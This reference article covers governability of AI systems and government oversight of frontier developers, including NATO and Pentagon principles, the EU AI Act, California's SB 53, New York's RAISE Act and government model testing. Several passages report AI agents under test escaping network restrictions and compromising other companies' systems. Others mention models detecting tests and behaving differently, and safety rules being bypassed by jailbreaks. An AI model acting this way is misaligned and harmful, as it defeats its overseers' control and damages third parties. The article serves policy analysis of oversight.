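# Governability and government oversight of frontier AI developers

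## What governability means, for an AI system and for its developer

In military AI policy, governability is people's ability to oversee an AI system, detect unintended behaviour, and disengage the system or switch it off. The U.S. Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, adopted a principle named "governable" in February 2020. In October 2021, NATO made governability one of its six principles for the responsible use of AI. Both had in mind systems that armed forces use, such as software that searches aerial images for targets.

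The most capable AI now comes from a handful of companies. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Most of these developers' models are general-purpose, meaning that one model can do many kinds of task, and other firms build it into many products. A defence ministry that uses such a model may be able to switch it off in its own operations and still know nothing about how the company is training the next version, or have no lawful way to make the company fix a fault. The official sense of governability can therefore be extended to developers, where it means a government's ability to know what an AI company is doing, lawfully require a change, and ensure that the company makes it in time.

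### NATO's definition

NATO's 2021 AI strategy frames all six of its principles as commitments by "Allies and NATO" about the AI applications they themselves develop or consider deploying. Under governability, they commit to keeping each application to its intended function and to building in suitable interaction between operator and machine, a way to detect problems, and a way to respond to them.

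NATO describes the operator's part as "appropriate human-machine interaction" but does not define "appropriate". Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of military AI principles and concluded that such phrases "raise as many questions as they answer". Liivoja thinks a more exact rule that holds for every system may be impossible, because the timing and degree of human involvement depend so heavily on the system and its surroundings. The phrase does not require a person to watch every step. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had already conceded in *AI Principles* (October 2019) that scale, time and cost rule out constant human attention, though people remain responsible for what the system does.

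NATO next asks for an ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which goes further than the law does. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. It breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict, since no such rule protects a force from its own weapons, but nobody would call it governable. According to the Board, detection in practice requires engineers and users to have a catalogue of the ways a system can fail, including enemy manipulation, changes the system makes to itself, and misunderstandings between operator and machine. For risky uses, the system must also detect when it has left the conditions it was built for, and then either call on a human operator or halt. All of this presupposes that someone has written down what the system is for. The supplier can do that for a target-recognition program, but the ministry has to do it separately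 for each use of a general-purpose model.

The last part of governability is the power to act when a system misbehaves, for which NATO gives "disengagement or deactivation" as examples. Disengagement can mean taking the system off a task while it keeps running, and deactivation means turning it off. Governability does not require an absolute off switch. In a footnote to its draft, the Board explained that armed forces already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, such as a shell in flight, so a stricter rule for AI could constrain the Pentagon. In the same footnote, it acknowledged that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable". The Board also noted that stopping a system safely is itself an engineering problem. A system that keeps learning while it works may learn the wrong lesson from an interruption, and the Board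 cited research on training methods that avoid this.

None of it is legally binding. Liivoja finds no single rule of international law that matches governability, though several come close. The law already forbids weapons whose effects the user cannot limit, and a weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate might count as one. Such a weapon would also make it hard for a commander to meet the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to endanger civilians.

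### The Pentagon's earlier wording

The Board recommended five principles in October 2019, and the U.S. Department of Defense adopted them with changes in February 2020 (*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*). In August 2021, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) still described the United States as the only country with its own ethical principles for defence AI. NATO's text followed that October, and its phrase about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences is identical to the Pentagon's.

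| | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "human or automated disengagement" | not mentioned | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| What people must be able to do | disengage or deactivate | disengage or deactivate | "take steps", with disengagement and deactivation as examples |
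| When | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | "unintended behaviour" |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes between the first two versions to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Some of the changes are substantive, though. The Board was worried about escalation, for instance when two sides' AI systems react to each other as in a stock-market flash crash, but the Pentagon dropped the reference to escalation. The Board would also have let a machine disengage the system, whereas the Pentagon left open who or what does it. Shanahan said that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. NATO restored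 a role for people, but its "such as" is looser than the American text, because an ally could satisfy it with some lesser step.

Not every ally has a principle by this name. Liivoja's comparison shows none in the British defence ministry's 2022 list, although the British do ask for clearly defined means of human control. American terms have also changed. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy that offers "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism" (Defense One, 2026). In June President Trump signed a directive on AI for national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not use the word "governable". Its nearest term is "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results, and to take corrective action. This definition preserves most of the 2020 idea. A companion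 term, "steerability", covers shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which the 2020 principle did not address.

### A common misreading

Some press reports gave the NATO principle a quite different meaning. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, covered a speech in London by Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy. It described governability as an addition to the 2021 strategy and said the principle would bring AI developers "within the purview of governments on both sides of the Atlantic". Bawaba AI published a similar account of new principles.

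The date is wrong, because all six principles are in the 2021 strategy. When NATO revised that strategy in July 2024, it listed them, including governability, as principles that Allies had already endorsed. Loutas gave the same history in a London summit interview that the Philippine News Agency carried as *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. NATO also says that the review board, which CoinGeek called newly minted, dates from October 2022.

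NATO Allies made commitments about their own AI applications. No company is a party to them, and NATO gained no power to inspect, license or penalise one. The revised strategy only has Allies and NATO's innovation bodies "encourage" industry to build systems in line with the principles. The principles may still affect a supplier, because an Ally can require human control in a contract and refuse to buy without it, but it is the contract that binds the supplier. A government needs national or European law to have authority over a developer with which it has no contract.

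### Governability in political science

Political scientists used the term "governability" long before defence ministries did. In the 1970s, they used it in a debate about states that had taken on more public tasks than they could handle. Later writers applied it to specialised policy fields that are hard to direct from above, a description that reasonably fits frontier AI.

Jan Kooiman, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the fullest account of governability. In *Interactive governance and governability*, Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues (2008) define it as "the overall capacity for governance of any societal entity or system". They divide any such system into those who govern, those they govern, and the interactions between the two, and treat governability as a product of all three. They complain that people too often see it only as a quality of the governors.

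Their running example is fishing. Tropical coastal waters hold far more varied habitats than temperate ones, so a fisheries ministry with the same staff and statutes faces a harder task in the tropics. Prices, technology and the fish also change, so a fishery that was easy to govern ten years ago may be hard to govern now under the same rules. They trace such difficulty to the diversity, complexity and dynamics of what is being governed. *Interactive governance and governability* (Kooiman, 2016) adds scale to that list.

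Kooiman's framework applies to AI developers with little adjustment. The governed are a small group of companies that release new models every few months and guard their methods as trade secrets. The governors are ministries, regulators and testing bodies, which interact with the companies through reports, tests, contracts and orders. If a company's models become much more capable while the regulator's staff and powers stay the same, governability has fallen, and an analyst who looked only at the statutes would miss it. The framework helps an analyst find where a weakness lies, but it does not specify how much capacity is enough.

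*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) comes closer to a test by grading AI institutions. To address "questions of governability", it adapts an older classification of the ways algorithms can be opaque. The easy cases include a sentencing tool whose maker keeps the formula secret, which a court could fix by ordering disclosure. Disclosure no longer solves the problem in the hard cases, where models can detect testing and behave differently, or form part of the oversight process itself. The paper grades six oversight arrangements from strong to failing on each of six questions, including whether an outside body has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system. It rates the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI "strong" for accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls.

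Across the six cases, legitimacy and protection from arbitrary power are strained more consistently than the ability to correct a system. The evidence is thin. Rost alone devised the framework and did all the grading, and the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the youngest and weakest institutions, so the effect of capability cannot be separated from that of poor institutional design. The paper presents its patterns as hypotheses, which seems right.

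### Four questions about a developer

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from institutional control, which helps make governability something a civil servant could check. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. A kill switch, for example, gives little protection if the person operating it does not know that anything is wrong.

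The four questions below are this reference's own synthesis, and no government or alliance has adopted them. The first three stay close to the conditions that Rosenbacke and colleagues set out. The fourth is a test of the government itself.

1. Can the government see what the company does?
2. Has it legal power to require a change?
3. Can it bring the change about in time?
4. Can courts and legislatures check the government?

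To see what a company is doing, the government needs to know more than what the company publishes. It needs to know about training under way, security failures, incidents, and the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Events at OpenAI in 2026 show that this can be hard even for the company itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents being tested there got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A government that relies on the company's reports cannot learn of a danger before the company recognises it.

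A government can influence a developer without having legal power over it. For example, a company that has promised to let officials test its models can withdraw the promise. A contract gives the government rights only as a customer, and only over what it has bought. A statute can bind a company that sells nothing to the government, but only if it covers the act in question. A power to demand documents does not include the power to halt a training run, and export controls may not apply to a dangerous product sold at home. Whether a government has the legal power to make a developer change therefore has to be answered separately for each kind of change it might want.

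Many arrangements that look sound on paper fail when they are used too late. An order to secure a model is of little use once a thief has copied it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want proof that a stop works, and regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". This standard is demanding but sensible for emergency powers. A drill costs little and can reveal, for example, that the official with the authority doesn't know whom to call.

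The fourth question is needed because a government that could order any company to do anything for any reason would score perfectly on the other three. Companies, civil-liberties groups and governments that expect to lose an election one day all have good reason to object to that form of governability. In August 2026, for example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the American government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its policy on military AI. Court review of this kind can slow the government down, which some officials will see as harmful to national security, but it also makes it reasonable to ask companies to let the government inspect them.

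### One model in three places

Suppose a defence ministry wants a language model to summarise intelligence reports. It can use the same model in three ways, which differ in who can switch the model off. That depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can run the model without its developer. A hosted model is one that users reach over a network while the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights.

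| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer or its cloud company | The developer, at any time | The developer; the ministry can only stop using it |
| A government cloud | The cloud company, in an area reserved for government | The developer supplies new versions; the government and the cloud company must approve them | The ministry or the cloud company |
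| The ministry's own machines | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry |

A developer that hosts its own model can restrict how customers use it and cut off their access. The court found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude includes safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Hosting therefore makes control easier for the government with jurisdiction over the developer, since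 a single letter to the company can affect every user. A European ministry that relied on the same service could be cut off by a foreign company that answers to another government.

The developer loses most of that power when its model runs in a government cloud. According to the court, American security agencies reach one version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic's limits on military use are "purely contractual", and the company has no direct view of what the Pentagon does with the model. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, declared that the company could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Government lawyers argued that the company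 might still tamper with a future update. They conceded that they had no evidence it could change the model on Pentagon systems without consent, S&P Global reported in *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. By August the court was treating it as undisputed that Anthropic had no back door.

The developer still has two kinds of influence. First, any habits of refusal or error it trained into the model will remain when the weights are moved to the government's cloud. The Pentagon can protect itself by testing a version before accepting it, and Anthropic told an appeals court that the Pentagon has the chance to do so, according to Axios in *Anthropic* (2026). Second, the developer can decline to supply the next version, and an old model loses its value quickly because the field moves so fast.

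American policy now requires something like this second arrangement. In its June memorandum, the White House told national-security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have an obvious interest in that rule, but a developer without access to the system also cannot detect when it is failing. NATO and the Pentagon both made detection part of governability, and under this arrangement the ministry must do it as well as control the off switch.

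Opinions differ on who should have final authority over an AI system's actions. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts that developers know their models' dangers best and should have a strong say in whether the most capable ones are released. But Wang argues that final authority over a particular action belongs with the organisation that authorises it and answers for the consequences. Wang is promoting a framework for such organisations, and writes about businesses rather than armies. The same division of authority is still plausible for defence, if the ministry has staff who can tell when a model is going wrong.

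With the weights on its own machines, the ministry depends on nobody. It can retrain the model, remove its refusals or shut it down, and the developer can neither see nor prevent any of this. In NATO's sense, the system may now be as governable as it can be. However, a regulator's power over the developer no longer extends to this copy. If the regulator orders the developer to correct a dangerous flaw, the company must fix its own version, but the ministry's stays unchanged until someone there installs the fix. If the developer has published the weights, the same is true of every downloaded copy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. Only outsiders with authority over the ministry, chiefly its own government, the courts and the legislature, can still force a change to its copy.

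## Deciding which developers to oversee and what they must report

A statute regulating AI developers must define which ones it covers, because many firms train or adapt AI models and few officials can judge a safety report. Legislators can choose among four tests: the computation used in training, the company's revenue, the model's capabilities, and a list of named developers. Each has different weaknesses, so the European Union, California and New York all use more than one.

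### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it from their plans, so a regulator can learn of a powerful model before training ends. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it is expensive. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early set of answers from the European Commission, puts the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold in the tens of millions of euros.

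Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. As training methods improve, developers can match last year's best model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models it was meant to cover. A company can also train a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

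Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities. But revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory that has billions from investors but sells nothing would fall below any revenue threshold. A fast-growing company could also fall below it in its first big year if the law uses the previous year's revenue. A group might also move its research into a separate firm with no sales, which is why California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

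A threshold based on what a model can do most directly addresses the concern about dangerous abilities, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once every new model passes them. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and some models can detect a test and behave differently.

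Regulators can name a company or model to cover cases that numerical thresholds miss, and the target can hardly evade being named. However, a list always lags behind the newest entrant, and officials could use it to single out a company they dislike. That worry is plausible after the August 2026 ruling that the American government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The EU limits this risk by publishing its criteria. *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used in training.

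Compute seems the best first filter, mainly because regulators can apply it early, but someone needs the power to correct its mistakes. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. It presumes that a model above a compute threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and it lets the Commission designate other models below the threshold.

### The compute test in numbers

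A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size. The other rows below use invented figures to show how the result changes.

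| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Three times the data | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Same size, but uses a tenth of its parameters at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
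| A small model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Below | Below |

Both thresholds match the statutes. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The example is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

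Even the developer of the small model in the last row has duties in Europe. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

The third row shows how a model's design can defeat the test. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations without making the model smaller. Neither law counts the computation a model uses after training, when it works on a user's problem, even though working longer often produces better answers.

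The EU can adjust which developers it oversees more easily than California can. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not amount to one, Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

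### What the EU AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give information to the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

A model with systemic risk brings further duties, which start before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text of Article 52 that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, then requires the provider to:

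- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- report serious incidents and possible corrections to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A provider can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice or by justifying another method. The Code defines "undue delay" in days. For example, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has also issued a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies less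 reluctant to report early.

The rules are weakest on mitigation. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (April 2026) objects that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, so the company decides what is acceptable. The objection is fair, though the Commission can now challenge a company's decision in individual cases.

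### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Before that date, it said it would still start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers, which it exercises in four steps, for cases where dialogue falls short.

1. The Commission requests documents or other information under *Article 91*. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
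2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It must first consult a board of member states, and it can appoint independent experts.
3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses any of these requests.

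An implementing regulation in force since 10 August allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, along with the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission may seek every level of access that the developer's own staff have, and more. It can also ask the developer to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test.

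Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If a provider offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

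The Commission can demand that a company mitigate a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction or recall, the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures before any proceedings begin, based on preliminary evidence of a breach. A fine takes longer, because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

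### What the AI Office has done since August

The Office began by setting up ways for others to alert it. On 3 August, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced a complaint tool, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for firms that build on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, and the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

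On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have the paperwork.

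The European Commission's tone hardened after incidents that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, names the two companies as recipients and says the Office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Nemko, a certification company, notes that a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing.

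The Office has so far publicly taken the first of the four steps. It probably cannot take the second at scale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can send letters to every major developer, but it can probably examine only a few models in depth each year.

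### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In April, Just Security identified California and New York as the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It adds duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

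A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must include their risk assessments.

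Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. These protections mainly cover staff whose job is to manage safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on general employment law.

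New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's model, but New York has a shorter reporting deadline and is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
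| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue |
| Incident report | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential reporting tool | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | General state labour law |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
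| Power to restrict or recall a model | Yes | No | No |

The two state laws mainly require developers to disclose information to the public and officials. Just Security objects that neither lets a regulator halt a release or require real mitigation. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with billions in sales. Disclosure still constrains developers somewhat, because they can be caught breaking their own published rules, and SB 53 penalises false statements about risk.

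### The federal effort to override state law

Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a federal statute that displaces it. Supporters of pre-emption argue that the most serious AI risks are national and that companies should not face fifty sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state laws without replacing them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needs Congress. In March 2026 it published a legislative framework that, according to Just Security, would pre-empt state regulation of frontier development while discouraging Congress from overseeing it. Bills to regulate frontier developers had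 meanwhile stalled in committee, partly over pre-emption.

OpenAI wants pre-emption on different terms. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress adopt the common core of SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, as national law. The law would also require yearly independent audits and federal testing of the most capable models, although the testers could not block a release. Congress would override state laws on the same risks only once that framework was in place. OpenAI would gain from a single set of rules, but its plan would protect the public more than pre-emption alone.

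So as of June, Congress had been asked to pre-empt the state laws but had not done so. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a federal task force under Jay Clayton as still shaping the government's relationship with developers. Developers have to comply with SB 53 now and prepare for RAISE unless Congress passes a statute pre-empting the state laws or a court strikes them down.

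### What reporting misses

Most public reporting starts when a company releases a model, but developers use their strongest models internally first, sometimes for months. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and a lot can change between summaries.

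European law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds a matching exclusion in the Act's scope. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) report.

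In the Commission's favor, providers must notify it of a systemic-risk model while still developing it, and must assess risks that arise from development. The European Commission (2024) also takes the view, based on a recital in the Act, that using a systemic-risk model internally can count as placing it on the market. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do. The Commission's case looks strongest for a model that the provider already sells in Europe and weakest for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

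Definitions of a reportable incident leave another gap. Under SB 53, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that hacks another company during a test but hurts nobody. OpenAI's own blueprint, written weeks before the company disclosed such a case, would require reports of critical incidents involving "deployed models".

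Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the OpenAI incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, according to an unsigned report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If the official is right, the companies' private warnings reached the regulator, but the public had no way to know that.

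Existing reports also reveal little about how much AI is speeding up AI development. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reports. The argument for disclosure is that regulators plan around the pace of progress. If a developer's models start doing much of its research, capabilities could jump between reports without any release or incident to warn regulators.

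OpenAI similarly suggests that developers share measurements of AI-driven progress with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. It wants outside assessors to check those measurements and to examine powerful models that developers use internally. But OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way yet to measure such progress. Until they do, regulators would have to ask for cruder facts, such as how much computing power a company gives to AI agents doing research and which tasks those agents finish without help. Companies will regard some of these figures as trade secrets, which is a good reason to let them report to a regulator in confidence, as the AI Act already does for evaluation results and incident reports.

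## Testing models and auditing developers before release

A regulator that relies on a developer's reports learns only what the developer measured and chose to disclose, so governments also want outsiders to test models and audit the companies that build them. Testers might have a model try to break into a mock computer network, while auditors might check whether staff respond when the company's monitoring system raises an alarm. Tests and audits are most useful before release, while the company can still fix a model or hold it back.

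### How a government test runs

In the United States and Britain, governments test models under agreements that companies sign voluntarily. CAISI's predecessor signed the first American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements provide for evaluations before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

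The developer next gives the testers access to the model, and the kind of access largely determines what they can learn. A model prepared for release refuses many dangerous requests. Testers who see only that version can measure how well the refusals hold up, but they may miss what the model could do without them, which is what would matter to someone who stole the weights. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but each developer decides whether to do so.

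In November 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. CAISI's newer agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. This lets a government weapons scientist compare a model's answers with classified information that the company's testers may lack.

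The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one of its tests, experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, and time how long the search takes. The UK government reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Still, the safety rules of every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. Officials can use such results to compare models, but they provide no obvious threshold for declaring a model safe.

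Finally, the testers share their findings with the developer, which can use them to fix the model, and with other parts of the government, which learn what the model can do. The developer decides whether to change anything. NIST calls the result "voluntary product improvements", and the UK government describes its institute as strengthening safeguards in partnership with AI companies. Neither body claims the power to hold up a release, whereas the EU AI Office can evaluate a model under legal powers backed by fines. Another US agency could act on the results of an American test under its own law, such as export control, but the testing agreement does not require it to.

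### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump began his second term by revoking an order that had made AI companies run safety tests and share the results. He reluctantly changed course in 2026 as models became better at hacking. On 21 May he refused to sign a draft order on advanced AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to endanger that lead, PBS reported. The version he signed on 2 June reduced the earlier draft's request for early access to new models from 90 days to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

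The order told agencies to set up two things within 60 days. One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of secret networks, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

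1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

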